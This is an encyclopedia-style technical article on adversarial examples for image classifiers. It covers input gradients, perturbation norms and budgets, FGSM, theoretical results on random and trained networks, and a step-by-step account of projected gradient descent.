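# Projected gradient descent and minimal adversarial perturbations in image classifiers

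## Image classifiers, input gradients and the first adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, layered functions controlled by a large set of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training on labelled pictures. Since 2013 researchers have known that a person who has these weights can usually make the network give a wrong label by changing the picture very slightly. An image slightly changed on purpose so that the classifier mislabels it is called an adversarial example, and the change added to the original image is called the perturbation, written $\delta$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the most common way to find such perturbations. It takes many small steps that raise the network's error, returning to a set of allowed images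 after each step. Researchers use it both to attack classifiers and to estimate how many of a classifier's correct answers would stay correct under attack.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier takes an image as a list of $d$ numbers, usually scaled between 0 (dark) and 1 (full intensity). A handwritten digit from the MNIST collection has 28 × 28 grey pixels, so $d = 784$. A colour photograph from CIFAR-10, which covers ten kinds of animal and vehicle, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $d = 3072$. ImageNet photographs are much larger and fall into 1,000 classes.

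Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, split the classifier into two parts. The layers of the network turn the pixel values $x$ into one score per class, $Z_1(x), \dots, Z_C(x)$, also known as logits. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which one can treat as probabilities:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{Z_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j(x)}}.$$

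The network's label for an image is the class with the highest score. During training, the network's error on an image $x$ with correct class $y$ is normally the cross-entropy loss, $L(x,y) = -\log p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability the network assigns to $y$. The loss is near zero when this probability is close to 1 and grows without limit as it falls toward 0.

The loss does not settle whether the label is right. For that one needs the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest other score:

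$$m(x) = Z_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} Z_j(x).$$

The label is wrong when the margin is negative. Loss and margin are close relatives, since a little algebra on the definitions gives

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right) \;\le\; L \;\le\; \log\left(1 + (C-1)\,e^{-m}\right).$$

With ten classes, a loss below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ guarantees a correct label and a loss above $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ guarantees a wrong one. Between these values, the label can be right or wrong. Raising the loss is therefore a good but imperfect substitute for the attacker's real goal of misclassification.

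### The gradient with respect to the pixels

Training needs to know how the loss responds to each weight. The algorithm that computes this, backpropagation, applies the chain rule from the loss backwards through the layers. Suppose the first layer computes $h = Wx + b$. By the time backpropagation reaches that layer it has produced $g = \partial L / \partial h$, and the derivative for the weights is $g x^\top$. The derivative for the pixels is

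$$\nabla_x L = W^\top g,$$

which takes one more matrix multiplication. This vector is the input gradient. It gives, for every pixel value at once, the direction in which a small change raises the loss and how fast the loss rises.

Every deep-learning library can compute the gradient that gives the attacker a search direction. One forward pass computes the scores and one backward pass computes the gradient. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) states that the simplest gradient attack needs only one call to backpropagation. Someone who could only run the network forwards would have to change each input value slightly, one at a time, to estimate the same gradient, which takes 3,073 forward passes for a CIFAR-10 image. An attack works much like training, except that it holds the weights fixed and changes the pixels to increase the loss.

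### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

Without some limit the attacker could replace a cat with a photograph of a dog, which would prove nothing. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. For images, the last of these is nearly always a cap on a norm, a measure of the perturbation's size. Four are common:

- $\ell_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.
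- $\ell_2$ is the Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- $\ell_1$ is the sum of all the absolute changes, $\sum_i |\delta_i|$.
- $\ell_0$ is the number of changed pixels, however large each change is.

The choice of norm affects how an attack looks. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) write that capping the $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm produces slight changes across the whole image, while capping the $\ell_1$ norm produces large changes to a few pixels, which resemble salt-and-pepper noise. Carlini and Wagner concede that no norm matches human perception perfectly, and others have since criticized the use of norms more sharply.

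The budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest perturbation size the attacker may use. The customary $\ell_\infty$ budgets for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are those in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses budgets from the literature that should leave an image's true label unchanged.

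| Images | Norm | Budget | Source | What the budget permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.3 | Mądry and colleagues | a black pixel may turn 30% grey |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues; Croce and colleagues | every colour value may move by about 3% of its range |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ | 0.5 | Croce and colleagues | all values may move by about 2.3/255, or one value by half its range |
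| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$ | 4/255 | Croce and colleagues | every colour value may move by about 1.6% of its range |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$ | up to 16/255 | Kurakin and colleagues | every colour value may move by about 6% of its range |

The MNIST budget is ten times the CIFAR-10 one because the digits are almost pure black and white. A change of 0.3 is easy to see but leaves the digit legible. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used 0.25 and report that people read such images easily. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues stopped at 16/255 because changes up to that size appear "as a small noise (if perceived at all)". Much smaller changes often fool undefended networks. Carlini and Wagner made one ImageNet network mislabel images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of at most 1/255. The budget also has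 an upper limit. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label correctly.

Figures for different norms are not directly comparable. A perturbation that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by the full $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. However, an attacker with that $\ell_2$ budget can change a single value by about sixteen times the $\ell_\infty$ limit.

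A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, weights and defence, and can therefore compute the input gradient. A black-box attacker has at most the model's outputs. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) lists the main types of black-box attack. In score-based attacks the model returns its scores for each query, and in decision-based attacks it returns only the label. In transfer attacks the attacker builds a surrogate model, runs a white-box attack on it, and submits the result to the target. Grey-box settings lie between white-box and black-box. Biggio and Roli observe that even a black-box attacker of an image classifier knows that the inputs are pixels and roughly what the classes are.

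Researchers adopted the white-box setting as the standard because it gives the worst case. Carlini and Wagner also argue that it is realistic, since an attacker with query access can train a substitute model and transfer the attack to the target.

Attacks can also be untargeted, where any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, which is harder because the attack must produce one particular wrong label. The difference matters most when there are many classes. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found that untargeted attacks could produce uninteresting errors, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog, so they also ran attacks towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

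### Two ways to pose the search

An attacker can fix the budget and ask for the most damaging perturbation inside it:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon,\;\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^d.$$

Or the attacker can insist on a wrong label and ask for the smallest perturbation that brings it about:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(x+\delta) < 0,\;\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^d.$$

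PGD approximately solves the fixed-budget form. Attacks that address the second form are called minimum-norm attacks. In both forms, the condition $x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$ ensures that the perturbed input is a valid image. A targeted attack replaces the loss on the correct class with the negative of the loss on the target class in the fixed-budget form, or requires the target label in the constraint of the minimum-norm form.

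An exact solution to the minimum-norm problem would also show whether an attack can succeed at any given budget. If the smallest successful perturbation of an image has size $r$, an attack can succeed with a budget above $r$ but not with one below it. Robust accuracy is the share of test images still labelled correctly under attack at a given budget, so it equals the share of images with $r$ above that budget, apart from ties at the boundary. Solving the minimum-norm problem once for each image therefore gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget, while a fixed-budget attack gives one point on that curve.

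Biggio and Roli nevertheless regard the demand for minimal perturbations as a misconception in security work. A minimal perturbation only just crosses the boundary between two classes. It is a good test of how sensitive the network is, but a small adjustment of the boundary would undo it. A real attacker who could change the image more would therefore use the largest perturbation allowed to get a confident wrong answer.

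### How the attacks developed

Biggio and Roli trace research on adversarial examples to 2004, when two groups showed that a spammer could get past a linear spam filter by altering a few well-chosen words. Some researchers then hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious examples. They attributed the low success rate to the detector's nonlinearity, but Biggio and Roli attribute it to the attack, which suited linear classifiers and had little success against others.

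In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017; first published in 2013, but the online copy carries the later date) posed evasion as a fixed-budget problem. Their algorithm takes a step down the gradient of the classifier's score for "malicious", projects the point back to the edge of the allowed region if it has strayed too far from the original, and repeats until the score stops falling. They tried it on MNIST with an $\ell_1$ budget, turning a "3" into an image that a support vector machine (an older type of classifier) labelled "7", though it barely resembled a 7. Adding five to ten keywords to malicious PDF files got almost all of them past a linear classifier. The plain attack did much worse against neural networks because their output was nearly flat far from the boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after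 a few steps. A classifier could therefore look robust because the search had stalled. When the researchers added a term that pulled the search towards known harmless files, it found many of the evasions that the plain gradient had missed.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, came to the problem in the same year from another side. Biggio and Roli recount that they wanted to understand what networks had learned, and expected that the smallest label-changing edits would visibly alter the object or its background. The edits turned out to be almost invisible. Szegedy and colleagues named the results "adversarial examples". They posed the minimum-norm problem with a chosen target label $l$ and, since an exact solution was out of reach, minimised a weighted sum instead,

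$$c\,\|\delta\| + L(x+\delta,\, l),$$

while searching for the weight $c$ that gave the smallest successful change. For the minimisation they used L-BFGS, a quasi-Newton method, which estimates the curvature of the function from earlier gradients and so chooses better steps than the gradient alone would give. It costs more too: *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) points to the extra memory for the curvature estimates and the many function evaluations needed to set each step length.

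In their experiments, a perturbation's direction mattered much more than its size. Adversarial perturbations with an average root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel reduced one small MNIST network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 on the same images caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused a 5% error rate. Some of the adversarial examples also caused errors in networks that had not been used to make them, which is the property that transfer attacks rely on. These error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks.

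In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the search to one step. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of the input gradient. They attributed its success to the largely linear behaviour of networks. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues took many smaller steps, clipping the image after each one to keep it within $\varepsilon$ of the original. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues formulated the iterated attack as constrained optimisation, called it projected gradient descent, and started it from random points in the allowed set. They also used it as the inner loop of a training method. Biggio and Roli complain, with some justification, that the projected gradient step had been in the security literature since 2013 and that deep-learning researchers had rediscovered it.

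### Finding an attack, measuring robustness, achieving it

Anyone can verify a successful attack by measuring the size of $\delta$, running the classifier once on $x+\delta$ and reading the label. A failed attack is only weak evidence that no adversarial example exists, because the search may have missed one, as experiments on neural networks with flat outputs had already shown in 2013.

This makes measuring robustness harder than attacking a classifier. Robust accuracy depends on every perturbation within the budget, and Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard (no known algorithm avoids running times that explode with problem size) even for networks with a single layer. An attack gives an upper bound. If PGD changes the label on 40 of 100 images, true robust accuracy is at most 60%, and a better attack may lower that bound. A certified bound, based on proof that no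 perturbation below a given size changes the label, gives a lower bound, often far below the true value. The reliability of a reported robust accuracy therefore depends on how hard someone tried to reduce it.

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist such attacks labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, but 45.8% under their strongest white-box PGD attack, with perturbations limited to 8/255. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still consider robustness to small norm-bounded perturbations largely unsolved, although they describe attacking as a straightforward matter of using the loss as the objective and backpropagating its gradient to the input.

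## Why a single gradient step is often enough

The input gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, while an attacker needs a change large enough to alter the label. The gradient at the starting image is reliable for a step of that size only if it stays roughly the same along the way. In a linear classifier the gradient is the same everywhere, so a formula gives the smallest successful perturbation.

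### The linear case

Consider a classifier with two labels that computes the score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and returns one label when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta = \sum_i w_i \delta_i$. Suppose the score is positive and the attacker may change each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$. Pixel value $i$ can then lower the score by at most $\varepsilon |w_i|$, which happens at $\delta_i = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, and all the values together can lower it by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. If the attacker instead faces an $\ell_2$ limit $r$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality caps the drop at $r\|w\|_2$, and a perturbation pointing directly against $w$ attains the cap. The score therefore reaches zero at

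$$\varepsilon_\infty = \frac{|s(x)|}{\sum_i |w_i|} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \varepsilon_2 = \frac{|s(x)|}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}},$$

and any larger budget flips the label.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, has a score of 1.5 and every weight has absolute value 0.02, and ignore the limits of the pixel range. The absolute weights add up to 61.44, so the $\ell_\infty$ minimum is $1.5/61.44 \approx 0.0244$, or about 6/255. The length of $w$ is $0.02 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.11$, so the $\ell_2$ minimum is 1.35. At the usual budgets, this image would count as vulnerable under $\ell_\infty$ (8/255) but robust under $\ell_2$ (0.5). An attacker trying to change as few values as possible would need to change at least 75, because moving one value across the whole range from 0 to 1 shifts the score by only 0.02.

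If each value still changes by 0.0244 but a coin toss decides the sign, most of the contributions cancel. Their sum has mean zero and standard deviation $\varepsilon\|w\|_2 \approx 0.027$, while the attacker needs 1.5, so the gradient direction is $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ times as effective as a typical random one. At exactly this size, only one of the $2^{3072}$ possible sign patterns brings the score to zero. Szegedy and colleagues had seen this contrast between noise and adversarial perturbations on MNIST.

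In general, the advantage over random signs is $\sum_i |w_i| / \|w\|_2$. It equals $\sqrt{d}$ when all weights have the same absolute value and falls to about $0.8\sqrt{d}$, or 44 in this example, when the weights follow a Gaussian distribution. The attack works because the score adds up weak evidence from many pixels. If the score depended on a single pixel, there would be no advantage.

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if the average absolute weight is $m$, the attack shifts the score by $\varepsilon m d$, which grows with the number of pixels while the change to each pixel stays the same. This assumes that $m$ does not shrink as $d$ grows. If the length of $w$ stays fixed instead, the shift grows only with $\sqrt{d}$, but that still makes high-dimensional inputs easy to attack. With more than two classes, the margin against each other class $j$ is a linear function with weights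 $w_y - w_j$, and the attacker computes the minimal perturbation for each of these classes and takes the smallest.

### The fast gradient sign method

FGSM applies this calculation to a neural network. Near the image one replaces the loss by its tangent, $L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x,y) + \nabla_x L \cdot \delta$. The gradient takes the place of $w$, and the $\ell_\infty$ perturbation that raises the tangent most is

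$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y)).$$

Taking the sign discards the magnitude of each gradient component, so every pixel value with a nonzero derivative moves by the full $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_2$ version keeps the gradient's direction and rescales its length to the budget.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two labels, FGSM is exact, because the loss rises whenever the score of the correct label falls. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell the digit 3 from the digit 7. It made 1.6% errors on unaltered images and 99% on FGSM images with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. They then ran the same one-step attack on models for which it is only an approximation:

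| Model | Images | $\varepsilon$ | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence in the wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | – |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, rescaled | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

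A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is not comparable with budgets in units of 1/255.

Goodfellow and colleagues took these results as evidence that networks are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation", whereas earlier speculation had blamed extreme nonlinearity. They argued that engineers prefer units such as maxout and ReLU, which outputs $\max(0,t)$, because nearly linear functions are easy to optimise, but that this near-linearity also makes networks easy to attack. RBF units respond only near a particular point in pixel space, and a network built from them made fewer errors under attack and had almost no confidence in the ones it made. However, the researchers could not train deeper RBF networks well enough to be useful.

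The error rates alone are weaker evidence for linearity than they appear. A budget of 0.25 is about ten times the minimum in the worked example, so a step in a roughly suitable direction can succeed even where the tangent is a poor approximation. Goodfellow and colleagues provide more direct evidence by plotting the ten class scores for one MNIST image as they varied $\varepsilon$ along the FGSM direction. The scores followed long straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of $\varepsilon$ instead of appearing only at isolated points. Their control experiments with noise also fit the linear calculation. The FGSM error rate was 89.4% without noise, 86.2% after training on images with random changes of $\pm\varepsilon$, and 90.4% after training with noise drawn uniformly from the same range. Random noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed direction,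 so it rarely resembles the attack.

### Networks with random weights

A theorem covering all networks is impossible because some networks resist small perturbations. Theorists therefore began with networks whose weights are random, as they are before training. In their setting, the network has one output, whose sign is the label, and the input has length $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical coordinate has size about 1.

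In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) studied gradient flow, the idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They proved that for any fixed input, with probability approaching 1 as the dimension $d$ grows, the flow reaches the other label after travelling a distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors and the constants, the perturbation for a 3,072-dimensional input is about 2% of the input's length.

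The proof requires each layer to be much narrower than the one before it. Inactive ReLU neurons effectively delete columns from the next layer's weight matrix, but a random matrix that maps many dimensions to few can still produce outputs in every direction after losing many columns. The gradient therefore cannot become small anywhere near the input. The score starts at no more than about $\sqrt{\log d}$ and falls at at least a constant rate along the gradient flow, so it crosses zero within a distance of order $\sqrt{\log d}$. However, the flow may change direction on the way, so the result does not establish that following the gradient at the starting point is enough.

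Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that it is enough for networks with one hidden layer of $k$ neurons,

$$f(x) = \frac{a_1\,\psi(w_1 \cdot x) + \dots + a_k\,\psi(w_k \cdot x)}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

Here $\psi$ is the activation function, each $a_\ell$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each $w_\ell$ is a Gaussian vector of length about 1. The argument for a smooth $\psi$ rests on three estimates, each of which holds with high probability:

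- The score $|f(x)|$ is at most of constant order. A sum of $k$ terms with random signs has a typical size of $\sqrt{k}$, which the denominator cancels.
- The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ has a length of constant order, for the same reason.
- The matrix of second derivatives stretches no vector by more than about $1/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors. Moving a distance $r$ therefore changes the gradient by at most about $r/\sqrt{d}$, which is negligible while $r$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{d}$.

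The first two estimates imply that the tangent approximation changes sign at distance $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$, which is of constant order. The third implies that the gradient hardly changes over that distance, so the approximation remains accurate. More precisely, if the gradient changes by at most a fraction $q$ of its length during a step, and the tangent approximation gives a change of $\eta$ in the score, then the actual change is between $(1-q)\eta$ and $(1+q)\eta$. For example, if $q = 0.1$ and the step is chosen to change the score by $-1.2 f(x)$, the actual change is between $-1.08 f(x)$ and $-1.32 f(x)$, so the sign flips.

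ReLU has no second derivative at zero, so Bubeck and colleagues bounded the change in the gradient directly. That change comes only from neurons that switch on or off between $x$ and $x+\delta$. Because each $w_\ell$ points in a uniformly random direction, the chance that a neuron switches equals the angle between $x$ and $x+\delta$, divided by $\pi$. For $d = 3072$ and a step of length 1, this is less than 0.6%. In a network with 100,000 hidden neurons, about 570 would switch, and the gradient would change by roughly a tenth of its length. This estimate covers a single direction fixed in advance. The theorem has to cover all directions at once, including the gradient's own, which depends on the weights. The conditions on width come from this stronger requirement.

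Later work mostly closed the gaps in the first results. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step result to any fixed number of layers. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width. Its proof needs the network to be nearly linear only along the line that the attack follows, rather than in every direction around the input.

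| Result | Random networks covered | Width condition | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth | each layer much narrower than the previous one | gradient flow |
| Bubeck and colleagues | two layers, smooth activation | $k$ grows more slowly than any exponential $e^{cd}$ | one step |
| Bubeck and colleagues | two layers, ReLU | $k$ between about $d\log^2 d$ and about $e^{d^{0.24}}$ | one step |
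| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth | narrowest layer above a fixed power of the logarithm of the widest | one step |
| Montanari and Wu | two or more layers, nearly any activation | any width that grows without limit | one step |

The restriction to fixed depth matters because, in the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, both the bound on the perturbation and the width the proof requires grow exponentially with the number of layers. They also proved that when depth grows as a suitable power of the input dimension, a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function. Such a network is useless as a classifier, but it has no adversarial examples.

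The constants in the theorems are large or unspecified, so the theorems do not predict the size of a perturbation for a given network. Simulations by Bubeck and colleagues give some evidence about this size. They drew random networks and inputs and looked for the shortest gradient step that changed the sign of the output. With one hidden layer and with $d$ and $k$ above 50, the sign changed within their search limit for all 10,000 samples, and the necessary step and the length of the gradient varied little with $d$ or $k$. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way once they were wide enough.

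### What training changes

Training moves the weights away from their random starting values to separate the classes, and could in principle remove the vulnerability. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a network with one sufficiently wide hidden layer can approximate any function, including one that stays constant around each training image, which a linear classifier cannot do.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, showed that for some data ordinary training produces a non-robust network even though a robust one exists. They considered two-layer ReLU networks and $m$ nearly orthogonal training inputs of length $\sqrt{d}$, each labeled $+1$ or $-1$. A simple robust network for these data has one hidden neuron for each training input, with weights that point at that input and a threshold so high that no other training input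 activates the neuron. Changing this network's prediction on a training input takes a perturbation whose length is a constant fraction of the input's own length, $\sqrt{d}$.

Gradient flow on the usual loss ends up somewhere else. Earlier work had established that, once the network labels all training inputs correctly, the direction of its weight vector converges to one that satisfies the optimality conditions of a second problem: find the smallest weights that give every training input a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Vardi and colleagues proved that every network satisfying these conditions has the same weak direction,

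$$z = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i x_i,$$

where $y_i$ is the label of training input $x_i$ and $\eta$ is a positive scale factor. Subtracting $z$ flips every training input with a positive label, and adding it flips every one with a negative label. If the two classes have comparable sizes, the length of $z$ is of order $\sqrt{d/m}$. With a number of almost orthogonal inputs proportional to $d$, this is a constant, while the robust network withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt{d}$.

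One direction works for all inputs because, under the optimality conditions, the weights of each hidden neuron are a combination of training inputs. In a neuron that raises the output, inputs with positive labels enter with a positive sign and inputs with negative labels with a negative sign. In a neuron that lowers the output, the signs are reversed. Since the inputs are nearly orthogonal, subtracting $z$ reduces the input to every neuron of the first kind and increases it for every neuron of the second kind. These many small effects add up, as in the linear classifier. The vector $z$ depends only on the training data, so it also works on any other network that training on the same data could produce, whatever its width or starting weights.

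Image classifiers are far from meeting these assumptions. Even with exactly orthogonal inputs, the theorem allows at most about $d/3$ training examples, which is 1,024 for images of CIFAR-10 size, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images that are not close to orthogonal. Vardi and colleagues report experiments in which the same perturbation changed the labels of almost all examples in much larger datasets. The theorem also proves only that $z$ exists, not that the input gradient at a given image points along $z$, so it is not a version of the one-step theorems for trained networks.

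In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to separate odd from even MNIST digits, with each image scaled to length 28. They then ran gradient descent from 1,000 images, and for most of them it found an adversarial example within a few units. This agrees with the scale of $\|x\|/\sqrt{d} = 1$ in their theorem. But gradient descent takes many steps, so the experiment does not show whether one step along the first gradient would have been enough.

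### Measuring local linearity

For a ReLU network, one can check the linear explanation exactly. The network divides pixel space into regions and is linear within each one, so a straight line between two images passes through a sequence of these regions. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed an algorithm that finds every point where the line enters a new region. They applied it to lines from test images to FGSM images that the network labelled differently. These lines crossed many boundaries, so the images and their adversarial examples did not lie in the same linear region. On an ordinarily trained MNIST network, lines in the FGSM direction even had more boundaries per unit length than lines in random directions, by a median factor of 1.36.

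A network can be close to linear along a step that crosses many boundaries, because each crossing may change the gradient very little. In the random network with 100,000 neurons, one short step crosses hundreds of boundaries, and the network remains close to linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised this and also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients in the regions along the line, finding an average difference of more than 250%. They concluded that the tangent is a poor approximation over the length of an FGSM step and that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption.

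This is good evidence that ordinarily trained networks are not nearly linear in the sense of the random-network theorems. It does less damage to the attack than to the explanation. For any score $s$, the change along the step is

$$s(x+\delta) - s(x) = \int_0^1 \delta \cdot \nabla s(x + t\delta)\, dt,$$

so only the part of the gradient that lies along $\delta$ matters, averaged over the path. The rest of the gradient can change completely without affecting the result. In fact, the lines that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured all ended at images on which one step had succeeded. The gradient at the start had been a good enough guide to the direction, even though it was a poor guide to the gradient further along.

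The same experiments found that networks trained to resist attacks, either on PGD examples or with DiffAI, a method that uses provable bounds, had up to five times fewer linear regions along a line. Robust networks were therefore closer to linear than ordinary ones, though Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether linearity causes the robustness. A perfectly linear function can be robust because the distance to its boundary is the score divided by the length of the gradient. Linearity makes the boundary easy to find, but the boundary is close to the image only if the function is steep relative to the score.

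### Why adversarial examples exist and why they are easy to find

Some explanations of adversarial examples address only their existence, including one from high-dimensional geometry. Suppose an input consists of 3,072 independent standard Gaussian values, so its typical length is about 55. If a classifier uses only the sign of the first value, each input's distance from the boundary is the magnitude of that value, which is below 2 for about 95% of inputs. By the Gaussian isoperimetric theorem, no other division into two equal halves keeps inputs farther from the boundary, so every classifier that uses both labels equally often has a boundary close to nearly all inputs. Daniely and Schacham cite similar theorems for the sphere, the ball and the cube.

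They also name the main weakness of this account. It applies to every classifier, so it would apply to people too, yet adversarial examples are puzzling because people can do the task without being fooled. Natural images do not follow a Gaussian distribution, so the geometric argument may not hold for them. The argument also does not show how to find adversarial examples. In the Gaussian example, the boundary is less than 2 away in one direction but tens of times further in a typical random direction. Montanari and Wu observe that the argument explains why adversarial examples are common, but not why FGSM finds them.

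Another explanation, which Montanari and Wu trace to work from 2019, is that some image features help to predict the label but change completely under an imperceptible perturbation. Ordinary training favours the use of these features because they improve accuracy on unaltered images. The vector $z$ in the theorem of Vardi and colleagues is a simple case. Its dot product with a training input has the same sign as the label, and a small step along it reverses the network's answer. This explanation would also help explain why perturbations transfer between networks trained on the same data. In an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, when a linear classifier and a maxout network both mislabelled an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Montanari and Wu consider the explanation compatible with approximate linearity, but fragile features could also exist in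 a network whose gradients did not help an attacker.

A single step works only if the gradient at the image has a substantial component towards the boundary and the score keeps falling along the step until the label changes. The existence of a nearby adversarial example guarantees neither condition, and finding the smallest perturbation is computationally hard in the worst case. The one-step theorems establish both conditions for random networks. For ordinarily trained classifiers, the evidence is mainly that the attacks succeed. Training can also break the second condition. Networks trained on FGSM examples gain some resistance to a single step, but Bubeck and colleagues point out that they remain vulnerable to attacks that take several steps and recompute the gradient at each one.

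## Running projected gradient descent, step by step

FGSM takes a single step of the maximum allowed size, using the gradient at the original image. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, so it can change direction as the gradient changes. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network.

### The algorithm

Given an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and an $\ell_\infty$ budget $\varepsilon$, the attacker chooses a step size $\alpha$ and a number of steps $T$. One run then goes as follows:

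1. Draw every $\delta_i$ uniformly from $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$ and clip $x+\delta$ to the valid pixel range. This is the starting point $x^{(0)}$.
2. Run the network forwards on $x^{(t)}$. If the label is wrong, the attack has succeeded and can stop. Otherwise, remember $x^{(t)}$ if its margin is the lowest so far.
3. Run the network backwards to get the input gradient at $x^{(t)}$.
4. Take the step $z = x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y))$.
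5. Project $z$ onto the allowed set to get $x^{(t+1)}$, and go back to operation 2 until $T$ steps are done.

Operation 4 is the FGSM step with $\alpha$ in place of $\varepsilon$. It is the steepest ascent step under the $\ell_\infty$ norm: no other step that changes each pixel value by at most $\alpha$ raises the linear approximation of the loss more. Under $\ell_2$, the steepest step of length $\alpha$ is $\alpha \nabla_x L / \|\nabla_x L\|_2$. In lecture slides from Purdue University, Chan (2020) derives the attack by linearising the loss again at each new point and maximising that approximation. The update on his slide projects only onto the pixel range $[0,1]$, which would allow a perturbation of up to $T\alpha$ after $T$ steps, so the attack also needs a projection that keeps the perturbation within the budget $\varepsilon$.

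A projection replaces a point outside a set with the closest point inside it. For $\ell_\infty$ it acts on each pixel value separately, and the budget and the pixel range combine into one clipping operation:

$$x^{(t+1)}_i = \min\bigl(\max(z_i,\ \max(0,\, x_i-\varepsilon)),\ \min(1,\, x_i+\varepsilon)\bigr).$$

With a budget of 8/255, a pixel value that starts at 3/255 may end anywhere between 0 and 11/255. For $\ell_2$, the projection onto the budget shortens the perturbation $\delta = z - x$ if it is too long and leaves its direction alone:

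$$x + \delta \cdot \min\left(1,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\right).$$

A perturbation of length 0.8 under a budget of 0.5 is thus multiplied by 0.625. The attacker then clips each pixel value to $[0,1]$. Since the original image is already in this range, clipping cannot move any pixel value farther from the original, so the result stays within the budget. The result may not be the allowed point closest to $z$, but any allowed point is enough for an attack.

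PGD raises the loss, so "ascent" would be a better word. It is called descent because optimisation problems are usually stated as minimisations, and Mądry and colleagues describe the attack as projected gradient descent on the negative loss.

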